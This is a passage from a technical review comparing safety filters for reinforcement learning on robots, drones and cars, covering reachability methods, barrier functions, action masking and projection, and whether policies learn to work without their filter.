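The intervention rate is easy to record, but it gives a slight correction the same weight as an emergency stop. A filter that reduced every acceleration by 1 per cent would have an intervention rate of 100 per cent but hardly affect the journey, while one that braked fully at one decision in ten would have a rate of 10 per cent and make the car almost undriveable. In the original drone tests of RTS, the version with a limited list of plans intervened less often than the full version but also reached fewer goals.

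Early intervention can make a filter's corrections gentler, even if it looks overly cautious. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) compares two filters on a real robot moving past a fixed obstacle. One uses a reachability value as its barrier function, and the other uses only the distance to the obstacle. The robot avoided a collision with both filters. The reachability filter began correcting between 0.9 and 2.1 s before the closest approach, compared with about 0.1 s for the distance filter. Its corrections were gentler, and the robot spent less of its path next to the obstacle.

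Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring the region in which the filter accepts states as safe, but the result depends on which states they count. In the example of the car and the wall, for speeds up to 10 m/s and distances up to 20 m, the linear barrier d − 2v accepts 60 per cent of the states from which the car can still stop. For the same speeds and distances up to 100 m, it accepts 93 per cent.

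An average over the whole region can also understate the difference between backups where the task is hardest. For a simulated drone flying under a ceiling, Yun and colleagues found that a learned backup could recover from 84 per cent of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60 per cent for a hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, where the task was hardest, the learned backup could recover from 69 per cent of states and the hand-designed one from 36 per cent.

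Wang and colleagues separate two kinds of error. The filter can wrongly reject a safe state (*false unsafe*), which reduces performance, or wrongly accept an unsafe one (*false safe*), which can cause a crash. Counting these errors requires the true viability kernel, so they do it only for a car with five state variables, whose kernel can be computed on a grid.

For larger systems they describe a substitute in which the engineer raises the filter's threshold until runs from random starting states have an acceptably low failure rate, then measures how much of the state space the filter still accepts. If 688 runs produce no failures, the engineer can be 99.9 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The engineer can then compare two filters calibrated to the same failure rate by how much of the state space each accepts.

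### BRSL: reachable sets from recorded motion

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) contains the broadest comparison of filters for reinforcement learning, testing its own filter, the Black-box Reachability-based Safety Layer (BRSL), against three others. One of the three, RTS, needs a model of the robot to compute its reachable sets, while BRSL computes them from recordings of the robot taking random actions in an empty space. The recordings for each robot contain 500 time steps, or 50 seconds.

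The policy proposes a sequence of actions with the help of a learned model that predicts what the robot will sense next. Starting from the robot's present state, BRSL then computes a zonotope for each step of this plan:

1. It fits a linear model to the recorded steps, which predicts the next state from the present state and action.
2. It applies the linear model to the current zonotope.
3. It widens the result to allow for noise and for the largest errors the linear model made on the recordings.
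4. It widens each dimension of the result again, by Lδ/2 in both directions, to cover states and actions that are not in the recordings.

Here L is a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much the next state can change per unit of change in the current state and action. The *covering radius* δ describes how far apart the recorded points are. If L is 2 and δ is 0.1, the extra margin is 0.1 in each direction. Selim and colleagues found that using the same L and δ for every dimension made the sets too large, so they estimate separate values for each dimension.

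BRSL tests for a collision by solving a linear program for v, the smallest value at which the robot's zonotope and the obstacle's would share a point if their coefficients could range from −v to v. The coefficients normally range from −1 to 1, so the sets overlap if v is 1 or less. Suppose the robot could be anywhere within 0.5 m of the 10 m mark, and a thin post stands at 10.3 m. Then v is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and the plan fails. If the centre of the robot's set moves back to 9.7 m, v rises to 1.2 and the plan passes.

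BRSL finds such a shift by computing the gradient of v with respect to each action. It moves the actions in the direction that increases v, keeps them within the robot's limits, and recomputes the sets. RTS instead samples alternative plans at random, which becomes slow when a plan contains many actions.

As with RTS, every accepted plan ends in a stop, and the robot continues with its last accepted plan if BRSL finds no new one in time. The safety proof therefore uses the same induction. Errors in the learned sensing model cannot invalidate the proof, because BRSL checks every plan against the reachable sets, but the proof does require correct values of L and δ. Selim and colleagues estimate L from the recordings, so they could underestimate it if the robot responds more sharply in a situation that the 50 seconds of random motion did not include. They found that 500 steps of data were enough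 in their tests, but leave a formal analysis of the required amount to future work.

### Five methods on four simulated robots

The other filters were RTS, SAILR and the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, which Selim and colleagues call SECAS after the title of Dalal's paper. The baseline was a policy without a filter. The learning agent used TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Two of the robots had to reach random goals among random obstacles. One was a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.25 m/s, and the other was a quadrotor that received velocity commands of up to 5 m/s in each direction. In the third task, a point-shaped robot earned the most reward by following a circle that extended beyond its permitted area. In the fourth, a hexarotor (a six-rotor drone) had to pass ten checkpoints in a steady wind.

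| Method | Turtlebot: goals | Turtlebot: collisions | Quadrotor: goals | Quadrotor: collisions | Point robot: collisions | Hexarotor: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRSL | 57% | 0% | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RTS | 52% | 0% | 66% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Safety layer | 53% | 0% | 59% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| SAILR | 48% | 7.3% | 61% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 14% |
| No filter | 42% | 48% | 54% | 59% | 11.4% | 63% |

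BRSL was the only method that had no collisions on any robot, and it reached the most goals. SAILR, which has no hard safety guarantee, had collisions on every robot.

Selim and colleagues write in their discussion that RTS and the safety layer had no collisions, but their results show collisions for both on the hexarotor. The RTS collisions are more surprising because its theorem rules them out when its conditions hold, so at least one condition must have failed. The wind may have pushed the hexarotor outside the tracking-error sets that RTS used, whereas BRSL's recordings included the wind.

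Wind could also explain the safety layer's collisions, because the layer's original model leaves out motion that the action does not cause. The study did not test either explanation.

Three of the four robots also moved more slowly with the safety layer than with any other method. The hexarotor averaged 3.1 m/s with the safety layer, 3.8 m/s with BRSL and 3.9 m/s without a filter. Selim and colleagues attribute the safety layer's lower rewards to its cruder, first-order description of the constraints.

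The table below gives mean computing times per decision on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

| Method | Turtlebot | Quadrotor | Point robot | Hexarotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRSL | 50 ms | 60 ms | 30 ms | 72 ms |
| RTS | 101 ms | 261 ms | 60 ms | 291 ms |
| Safety layer | 22 ms | 40 ms | 16 ms | 49 ms |
| SAILR | 31 ms | 45 ms | 20 ms | 68 ms |
| No filter | 10 ms | 21 ms | 9 ms | 33 ms |

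These times include more than the filter's computation, since the unfiltered policy alone took 33 ms on the hexarotor. The safety layer added 16 ms there, although its formula needs only a few multiplications, so the absolute times may depend as much on the software as on the methods.

The goal-reaching robots made a decision every 100 ms. BRSL's average computing times are below that, but individual times vary. If the hexarotor had faced the same deadline and its times had been normally distributed with the reported standard deviation of 35 ms, about a fifth of its decisions would have been late. The robot would then have kept following its previous plan, so the only effect would have been to delay the policy's next choice.

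RTS averaged more than 100 ms on three robots. The drone in the original RTS system received a new plan only once a second, so 261 ms would have been fast enough for it. RTS spends much of its computing time converting zonotopes into lists of flat faces, and these lists can grow exponentially with the number of generators. BRSL's linear program avoids this conversion.

### How much weight the study can bear

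Selim and colleagues designed one of the filters they compared, and presumably knew best how to tune that one. They report percentages but not the number of test runs, so RTS's 2 per cent collision rate could mean one collision in 50 runs. The obstacles also stood still, so the tests left out the hardest part of driving in traffic.

The figures for the unfiltered quadrotor are also inconsistent. It reportedly reached its goal in 54 per cent of runs and collided in 59 per cent. Each run ended when the robot reached its goal, crashed or ran out of time, so these shares cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. Either the figures come from different sets of runs, perhaps because one includes training, or one of them is wrong.

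A second paper from the same group, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022), gives another reason for caution. It replaces BRSL's gradient steps with an optimisation that searches directly for the safe action closest to the policy's. It also assumes that the robot's dynamics are linear. The tests again used a Turtlebot and a quadrotor, random obstacles and TD3.

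This time the unfiltered policy collided in 17 per cent of the Turtlebot runs and 22 per cent of the quadrotor runs, compared with 48 and 59 per cent in the BRSL study. It also reached fewer goals. The collision rate without a filter can evidently differ by a factor of almost three between similar experiments, so it is a poor baseline for measuring how many collisions a filter prevents.

The ranking of the filters was more consistent. The safety layer again had no collisions on these two robots, while SAILR collided in about 5 per cent of runs. The new predictive filter also had no collisions, and it reached the goal in 55 per cent of the Turtlebot runs and 68 per cent of the quadrotor runs, more than any other method in that comparison. It took about 80 ms per decision on both robots, longer than BRSL had taken.

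### Reachable sets and barrier functions on a motorway

Traffic is harder for a safety filter than fixed obstacles because the filter has to predict what other drivers will do. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff compare two filters that make this prediction differently. They built their test scenes from drone recordings of German motorways, replacing one recorded vehicle in each scene with the car under test.

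Their reachability filter works on a whole trajectory, which the policy proposes every 0.4 s for the next 2 s:

1. It computes every position that the other vehicles could reach within limits on their acceleration and the traffic rules.
2. It computes a set of states in which the car would keep a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind, and requires the trajectory to end there.
3. It computes the positions the car itself could reach without a collision, and extracts connected corridors through them.
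4. It solves one quadratic program for the car's motion along the road and another for its sideways motion, each time staying as close as possible to the policy's proposal.

If it finds no solution, the car follows the previous trajectory, and if that runs out, it performs an emergency manoeuvre. The guarantee is of legal safety, so it covers only collisions that would be the car's fault.

The baseline was a barrier-function filter that Xiao Wang had published earlier. It assumes that the vehicles ahead brake as hard as they can in their current lanes. In an example scene, both predictions were safe for the next 0.4 s. Over 1 s, the barrier filter's prediction missed another car's lane change, while the reachable set included the car's actual path.

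Wang and Althoff then gave both filters random actions and planning horizons from 0.04 to 4 s. The barrier filter caused a collision or left the road in a larger share of runs as the horizon grew. The reachability filter did neither in any run at any horizon.

This is good evidence that a worst-case assumption about braking is not enough for long plans, but weaker evidence against barrier functions in general. Wang designed the barrier filter for a single time step, and the longer horizons required an extension that estimates the car's future states. A barrier function using the better traffic prediction might have performed much better, but the comparison did not include one.

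Even with the reachability filter, 11.5 per cent of the scenarios ended in a collision that the study attributes to another vehicle. The other vehicles followed recorded movements and could not react to the car under test, so real drivers might have avoided some of these collisions.

The filter took 473 ms per decision on average, so the tested version was too slow to replan every 400 ms in a moving car. Predicting the traffic took 185 ms of that time, and the two optimisations together took 112 ms. Wang and Althoff expect to reduce the total by removing the Python parts of their software.

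One source of conservatism is that the quadratic programs need a convex set of final states. Simplifying the original set to make it convex removed about 8 per cent of its area and took 2 ms. A general-purpose method took 186 ms and removed slightly more.

The second source is that the filter considers braking but not swerving into another lane. Wang and Althoff justify this by showing that the safe states based on swerving cover a smaller area on average than those based on braking. This does not show how much swerving would add, because two sets of similar size could overlap almost completely or hardly at all. Finding out would require the area of their union.

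### Comparisons from 2026

Yun and colleagues compared four hard-guarantee filters on the wave-following vehicle and the drone that has to fly a loop under a ceiling. They trained ten policies for each method and tested each policy in 1,000 episodes. The errors in the table are root-mean-square distances from the planned path.

| Filter | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
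|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Backup barrier function, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Backup barrier function, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The last row is the method the paper proposes, and its improvement over the row above shows how much a better backup helps. The learned backup enlarged the vehicle's recoverable region from 23 to 33 per cent of the states examined. In a separate test with a longer backup manoeuvre, it recovered 98 per cent of the viability kernel on one cross-section. Training the backup took 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the drone.

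With shielding, the vehicle still crossed its limits in about 220 of 10,000 episodes, by up to 0.67 m. Bastani's proof rules out such violations, so at least one of its conditions did not hold in this test. A filter can therefore lose its guarantee even in an ordinary simulation, without wind, worn tyres or an attacker.

The drone followed the path more closely with the hand-designed backup barrier function than with shielding. Kim and colleagues found that shielding changed fewer nominal actions than a backup barrier function. These results seem to conflict but can both be correct, because a barrier function may make more corrections than shielding but smaller ones. The studies also used different tasks and backups.

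An ordinary barrier function can fail if its quadratic program has no solution. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) reports eight safety violations from this cause in trials with a simulated ground robot. A version with a backup barrier function, whose program always has a solution in theory, had none in the same trials.

### Computing before and during operation

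Much of the difference in speed comes from when each method does its computation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that Hamilton–Jacobi methods do most of it in advance, while predictive safety filters do most of it at each decision. Barrier functions fall between the two.

Learning a filter shifts more of the computation to the design stage. Wang and colleagues trained a neural barrier function for their five-variable race car in an hour. Training a safety value with reinforcement learning took 6 to 12 hours on ordinary processors, or less than an hour on a graphics card.

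The times in the next table come from different robots and computers, and some include the policy's own computation, so differences of a few milliseconds mean little. But a filter that needs 300 ms suits a different robot from one that needs 1 ms.

| Method | Guarantee if its conditions hold | Computation before operation | Computation per decision | Main source of conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
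| Safety layer | None beyond the predicted next step | Train a small network on logged steps | A short formula; 16–49 ms in the BRSL study | Fixed margins around each limit |
| Control barrier function | The state stays in the safe set | Find a valid function and prove it | A small quadratic program; about 0.5 ms for a drone | A safe set smaller than the viability kernel |
| Shielding | No violation | Design a backup and prove its terminal set | One simulated recovery; 1–3 ms | The backup, and switching to it after one step |
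| Gatekeeper | No violation | The same as for shielding | Many simulated plans; 1–11 ms | The backup, and a limited search for switching times |
| Backup barrier function | No violation | The same, plus optional training of the backup | A simulation and a quadratic program; 0.3–33 ms | The backup |
| Predictive safety filter | No violation, or a chosen probability of none | Compute a terminal set and error bounds | An optimisation over a whole plan; about 80 ms in the test by Selim and colleagues | A short horizon and tightened limits |
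| SAILR | A limit on the discounted probability of failure | Obtain a backup and estimate its risk | Network evaluations; 20–68 ms | A weak backup or a low threshold |
| RTS | No collision | Compute reachable sets for all plans | Slicing and sampling; 57–291 ms | Wide error bounds and a small family of plans |
| BRSL | No collision | Record motion and estimate L and δ | Reachable sets and gradient steps; 30–72 ms | Margins for noise and unrecorded states |
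| Polynomial reachable sets | No collision during the period checked | Optionally compute some sets | A mixed-integer program; 4–140 ms | Approximation errors over all actions |
| Online reachability for traffic | No collision that is the car's fault | Check the model against recordings | Traffic prediction and two optimisations; 473 ms | Allowing for every lawful movement of other vehicles |
| Hamilton–Jacobi table | No violation from any state in the viability kernel | Solve a game on a grid, for up to about six variables | A table lookup | A wide disturbance bound |
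| Learned safety value | None unless the network's error has a proved limit | Train a network, for about 1–25 hours | A network evaluation | A threshold raised to cover the network's errors |

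## Whether filtering the actions helps or harms learning

One view is that filtering harms learning because the policy learns partly from the results of actions it did not choose. The filter stops the policy from trying some actions and makes it repeat others, and a policy never trained on the results of its mistakes may always need the filter. The opposing view is that filtering helps by preventing failures. A crash usually ends a training run, so an untrained policy without a filter keeps restarting and seldom reaches the later stages of a task. Early experiments gave some support to both views. Dalal and colleagues found that their agents learned faster with the safety layer, while the quadrotor tested by Fisac and colleagues learned slowly as long as its filter kept interrupting.

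### Which actions the learner gets to try

Krasowski and colleagues classify filters by how they change an action. *Action replacement* substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposed one. The substitute may be a fixed fail-safe action, such as full braking, or a random choice from the safe actions. *Action projection* moves the proposed action to the nearest safe one. *Action masking* lets the policy choose only among safe actions.

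Suppose the car is 10.5 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, so it must brake at about 2.5 m/s² or harder. The policy can choose any acceleration from −5 to 5 m/s². The table shows what the car does under an untrained policy that samples uniformly from this range, and under a policy that has learned to favor accelerations between 1 and 3 m/s².

| Method | Untrained policy | Policy that proposes 1 to 3 m/s² |
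|---|---|---|
| Replacement with full braking | −5 in three-quarters of decisions, otherwise anything from −5 to −2.5 | always −5 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | anything from −5 to −2.5, evenly | anything from −5 to −2.5, evenly |
| Projection | −2.5 in three-quarters of decisions, otherwise anything from −5 to −2.5 | always −2.5 |
| Masking | anything from −5 to −2.5, evenly | between −3.5 and −3 |

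Projection makes the learner try the edge of the safe range far more often than the inside. Random replacement explores the whole range but ignores the policy's preferences. Masking keeps those preferences in order, because it squeezes the full range of actions into the safe range:

executed action = lowest safe action + (a − lowest action) × (width of safe range)/(width of full range)

If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, masking is simpler. It sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose the policy gives braking a probability of 0.2, constant speed 0.3 and acceleration 0.5. If acceleration is unsafe, the probability of braking rises to 0.4 and that of constant speed to 0.6.

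Masking needs the whole set of safe actions, whereas replacement needs only one. Krasowski and colleagues found no existing method of masking for continuous actions, so they devised the formula above. They require the safe range and the full range to have the same centre. The car at 10.5 m does not meet this condition, because all its safe actions involve braking, but the formula still gives safe actions there.

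Projection can also leave the policy with very few safe actions at later steps. If the car is 12 m from the wall and the policy proposes an acceleration of 5 m/s², projection reduces this only to about 4.7 m/s². That uses up the stopping margin, so the only safe action at the next step is full braking. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments after the policy proposed a few unsafe actions in a row.

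### Four ways to record a corrected action

After each step, the learner stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the filter has changed the action, for example from a proposed acceleration of 3 m/s² to −2.5 m/s², the designer must decide which of the two to store.

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 3 | the reward received |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 3 | the reward received, minus a penalty |
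| Executed action | −2.5 | the reward received |
| Both | 3 in one record, −2.5 in another | with the penalty for 3, without it for −2.5 |

Recording the executed action is accurate, but it does not suit every algorithm. *On-policy* algorithms, such as PPO, assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions, but a policy that tends to accelerate would hardly ever choose −2.5 m/s². *Off-policy* algorithms, such as SAC and TD3, can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose.

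Storing the proposed action avoids this mismatch, but the learner then has a record in which an acceleration of 3 m/s² slowed the car down safely. The penalty, which can be fixed or grow with the size of the correction, discourages the learner from proposing that action again.

### The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues

Krasowski and colleagues compared these choices on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone could move only in a vertical plane, which gave it six state variables and two actions. They trained TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous and one with discrete actions, using ten random seeds for each. Every filter used the same controlled invariant set, so differences in the results came only from how the filters changed the actions and what the learner recorded.

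No filtered policy broke a safety rule during training. The unfiltered policies still broke some after their scores had levelled off.

On the drone task, random replacement gave a higher average reward than projection or masking when the learner stored the proposed action. It also changed far fewer actions than projection. Its intervention rate cannot be compared with the figure for masking, because that figure measures the size of the set of safe actions instead of the share of decisions changed.

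A fixed penalty for interventions improved both replacement and projection. With the penalty, policies trained with either method earned more reward than the average unfiltered policy and needed fewer corrections. Storing the executed action helped projection but harmed replacement, especially with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement suffered because it changes actions more, so the stored action is one the policy was unlikely to choose.

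They recommend replacing unsafe actions and adding a penalty, partly because this is easy to build. They advise using projection mainly when a barrier function or predictive filter is already available, because small numerical errors sometimes left its optimisation problem without a solution.

The benchmark is careful, but two small tasks are a narrow basis for a general ranking. Krasowski and colleagues argue that the results should carry over to larger machines because engineers often represent these with a simple model plus a disturbance. That argument is good for the safety check but weaker for learning. In both tasks, the policy must return to a point in the middle of the safe set, so safe actions tend to be useful too. But a racing car often does best at the edge of its safe set, where projection would put it and a random safe action usually would not.

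Results from other studies in their survey are more mixed. Brosowsky and colleagues found that agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection in adaptive cruise control. Ceusters and colleagues found that a fail-safe action worked better than a random safe one in energy management.

### Placing the projection in the environment or in the policy

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf and colleagues examine why projection can hold learning back and compare two ways of including it in training. In the *environment version*, the learner treats the filter as an unknown part of the environment, so the learning algorithm stays the same. In the *policy version*, the projection is the last layer of the policy network, as in OptLayer, and training accounts for how changes in the network's output affect the executed action.

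They prove that the best achievable total reward is the same in both versions, but a learner may not find a policy that achieves it. Algorithms such as TD3 use a second network, the *critic*, to estimate Q(x, u), the total future reward after action u in state x. Training then shifts the policy's action in the direction that increases Q.

Suppose the best action for the car at 10.5 m is −4 m/s², and the policy proposes 1 m/s². The filter turns this into −2.5 m/s², as it would a proposal of 0 or 2 m/s². Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. It removes the learning signal in both versions:

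- In the environment version, an accurate critic gives all these proposals the same value. Q is flat, so it does not show which way to go.
- In the policy version, the critic judges only executed actions, and its slope at −2.5 correctly points towards −4. But training multiplies that slope by the rate at which the executed action changes with the proposed one. Here that rate is zero.

If the action has several components, projection blocks only the direction perpendicular to the edge of the safe set, so the policy can still improve along the edge. At a corner, projection blocks more directions.

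Aliasing tends to do less damage in the environment version because a real critic is never perfectly accurate. Its errors can create a slope where the true value is flat, and that slope may be enough to move the policy. In the policy version, the slope there is exactly zero regardless of the critic's accuracy.

The difference disappears for some algorithms that choose actions at random. A2C, for example, makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected, and its critic estimates the value of states only. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both versions produce identical updates in this case.

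### Restoring the lost signal

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction, w‖u − u′‖², where u is the proposed action and u′ the executed one. For the car, the penalty is 12.25w for a proposal of 1 m/s² and 6.25w for a proposal of 0, so the learner can reduce it by proposing actions closer to the safe range.

The environment version subtracts this penalty from the reward. The policy version can add it directly to the training loss, but the penalty then moves proposed actions only to the edge of the safe set, where it becomes zero. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a *penalty critic*, a separate network that predicts the sum of present and future penalties. Training with this critic can move proposed actions well inside the safe set if that makes later corrections less likely.

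These methods were tested on a pendulum, a planar drone, a point robot steering around obstacles, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. The table gives average returns with TD3 over seven training runs (higher is better). For each remedy, it shows the best result from four values of w.

| Task | Environment version | With reward penalty | Policy version | With direct penalty | With penalty critic |
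|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy version did worse than the environment version on every task except the pendulum, and some of its training runs never converged. Adding a remedy let it match or beat the environment version, but training took about 3 to 12 times as long.

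The results also show that penalising interventions does not always help. On the pendulum and the building, TD3 did worse with a reward penalty than without one, even at the best of the four weights. With A2C on the obstacle task, the average return was −19.5 without a penalty, −22.0 with the smallest weight and −56.1 with the largest. The largest weight also raised the average number of interventions from 57 to 100, although the penalty is meant to reduce them. The shortest path in this task runs close to the obstacles, so safety and performance conflict. A penalty that works well for a hovering drone may therefore be harmful for a robot in a crowded space.

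Action aliasing may also help explain the RTS drone's 90.6 per cent intervention rate. According to Krasowski and colleagues, RTS stores the proposed action without a penalty, so the training signal did little to steer the drone's policy away from unsafe plans.

### When a filter does not lower the best possible performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not limit what a policy can eventually achieve. Their theorem is about a *perfect filter*, which has two properties:

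- whatever the policy proposes, the executed action keeps every possible next state inside the viability kernel;
- if the proposed action already does this, the filter leaves it unchanged.

This is the least restrictive filter that Hamilton–Jacobi methods try to compute. The theorem also assumes that every training run starts inside the kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that the system, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. Under these conditions:

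1. The system never fails during training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that is certain to converge on ordinary problems of this kind also converges behind the filter, provided that its other requirements still hold, such as trying enough different actions.
3. If the learned policy is within ε of the best possible return behind the filter, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best policy that never fails.

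The third result follows from comparing two equations. Let W(x) be the highest expected total reward from state x, and let φ(x, a) be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a. Behind the filter,

W(x) = max over all a of { r(x, φ(x, a)) + γ E[W(x′)] }

where r is the reward and x′ is the next state. As a runs through all the actions, φ(x, a) runs through exactly the safe ones, because the filter executes only safe actions and leaves each of those unchanged. The equation is therefore the same as

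W(x) = max over safe a of { r(x, a) + γ E[W(x′)] }

which defines the best return without any failures. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are equal.

The theorem is consistent with the losses that Markgraf and colleagues found. It shows that, with the filter in place, some policy performs as well as the best safe one, but a deep network trained with gradients may still fail to find it. The theorem also does not cover how long learning takes. It compares only with policies that never fail, so a policy that occasionally fails might still earn more reward.

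### Whether practical filters meet the condition

Most practical filters reject some safe actions. The same proof works for many of these filters if "safe" is replaced with "permitted by the filter", but training can then do no better than the best policy the filter permits.

For example, suppose the car is 20 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and has to stop 1 m from the wall as soon as possible. With a perfect filter, it can drive on for 0.9 s and then brake fully for 2 s. With the linear barrier d − 2v, it must slow down immediately and needs about 6 s just to reach the 1 m mark, a delay of about 3 s that training cannot remove.

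Some filters also break the assumption that the executed action depends only on the current state and the proposed action. RTS and gatekeeper may continue an earlier plan, so the result of a proposal depends partly on that stored plan, which the policy may not observe. Including the plan in the state would solve this. A filter that adjusts its error bounds or threshold during training is harder to fit into the theorem, because the learner's problem keeps changing.

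Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a small wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a fixed point without hitting pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned the most reward by driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. The observations had 40 or more components, far too many for a grid, so they used reinforcement learning to train a backup policy and an estimate of each state's safety.

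One filter used the learned safety estimate alone. The other simulated up to 100 steps of the backup policy after each proposed action and accepted the action only if the robot could come to rest safely. The baselines were ordinary SAC, which ended a run at the first violation, and constrained policy optimisation. Each method was run with five random seeds.

The simulation-based filter allowed no violations while the task policy was being trained. The filter that used only the learned estimate allowed some, but fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method. Both filtered policies scored at least as well as the unfiltered ones. In the Circle task, training with the simulation-based filter was also much faster and led to a higher final score. In the Goal task, where the shortest route often missed the obstacles, the filter affected learning speed less.

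This is good evidence that an imperfect filter can help in practice, though it does not test the theorem directly. A perfect filter cannot raise the best possible return, because an unfiltered policy could choose the same safe actions. The unfiltered SAC agents in the Circle task therefore had not found the best policy, so the filter helped by making learning easier.

The comparison leaves out the training of the filter's backup policy, which took 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 for the Goal policy and 150,000 for the Circle policy. The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policies. An engineer can reuse the same filter for other tasks with the same robot and obstacles, so the extra training matters less if there are many tasks to learn. Someone training a single policy in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, might do better without the filter.

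### Taking the filter away after training

A policy can get a perfect score with a filter without learning to be safe. Suppose a car's task is to reach a wall quickly. Its policy always proposes full acceleration, and the filter always brakes just in time to stop at the wall. Changing the policy would not improve its score, even though the car would crash on its first run without the filter.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of dependence. They trained 880 agents with PPO or SAC to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The docking filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached. They used ten random seeds per configuration and tested each final policy 100 times with the filter on and off.

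The table shows the share of successful tests for PPO agents trained with a filter that simulates a backup controller and switches to it when necessary.

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
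| Docking, three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the safety filter. Within one configuration, only some random seeds produced dependent agents. Dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, and less common with a penalty for interventions. The penalty in the docking tasks was only 0.001 points per intervention, compared with 1 point for docking. They did not test whether a larger penalty would have worked better.

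The agents that performed best when run without a filter had usually trained without one, with a penalty for violating constraints. If training has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a filter with a penalty for interventions. They also found that agents learned better with filters that switch to a backup than with barrier functions. They attribute this to the switching filter not intervening until the last moment, which gives the learner more varied experience. This agrees with the good results for replacement in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues.

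There is reason to be cautious about claims that safe methods learn faster. An attempt to reproduce earlier studies from the original code showed that some had given the safe methods easier starting states or better-tuned settings. Correcting for this removed almost all the reported improvements.

In more recent results, the trained policy's dependence on the filter ranges from almost complete to very little. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained teams of simulated robots with SAC behind a barrier-function filter. Without the filter, the robots collided in 98 per cent of episodes. *SAFTER* (2026) trains a simulated four-legged robot with a filter that checks whether a backup can still recover. Its policy succeeded in 99.7 per cent of runs with the filter and 95.1 per cent without it, so removing the filter made failures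 about 16 times as common.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that agents did worse on three control tasks when the researchers disabled the filter and its penalty together. On a cart balancing a pole, for example, the average time between control updates, which the method is designed to lengthen, fell from 0.308 to 0.167 s. The test cannot separate the effect of the filter from that of the penalty.

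### Training a policy to work without its filter

Gadipudi and colleagues want to remove the filter because a central filter for a whole team of robots is slow. It needs every robot's state and proposed action, and the number of constraints grows with the square of the team's size. For 20 robots, each decision took 16.9 ms with the filter, compared with 0.6 ms per robot for the policy alone.

They give two reasons for the 98 per cent collision rate. The critic overvalues unsafe proposals, because the filter corrected them before they could do harm. The training data also contain few near-collisions, so the policy has not learned what to do when one is about to happen. They address each cause separately:

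1. The policy learns only from the executed actions, through *implicit Q-learning*, a method that never asks the critic to judge actions outside the training data.
2. The researchers generate artificial states in which robots are close to each other or to obstacles, compute the filter's action in each, and train the policy to imitate it. The robots never have to enter these states during training.

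They also prove that imperfect imitation can do only limited harm when the policy directly controls each robot's velocity. The filter requires ḣ ≥ −αh, where h is the distance to a collision minus a safety margin. If the policy never breaks this rule by more than ν, h never falls below −ν/α. With ν = 0.1 m/s and α = 2 per second, a robot enters its safety margin by at most 5 cm. The errors do not build up over time because the rule becomes stricter as h falls.

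This guarantee depends on how large the policy's errors are in the states it visits. Training measures those errors only in the sampled states, so a bound on the probability of collision also requires the samples to cover the states the policy visits in use.

In simulation, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without a filter. By the rule of three, the true collision rate in that mix of episodes is below about 0.17 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Policies given information about the whole scene had collisions in up to 8.3 per cent of episodes. A policy trained with three robots also worked without collisions in teams of up to eight, and the researchers flew up to five small Crazyflie drones at once without a filter.

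### Training with the filter that will stay on

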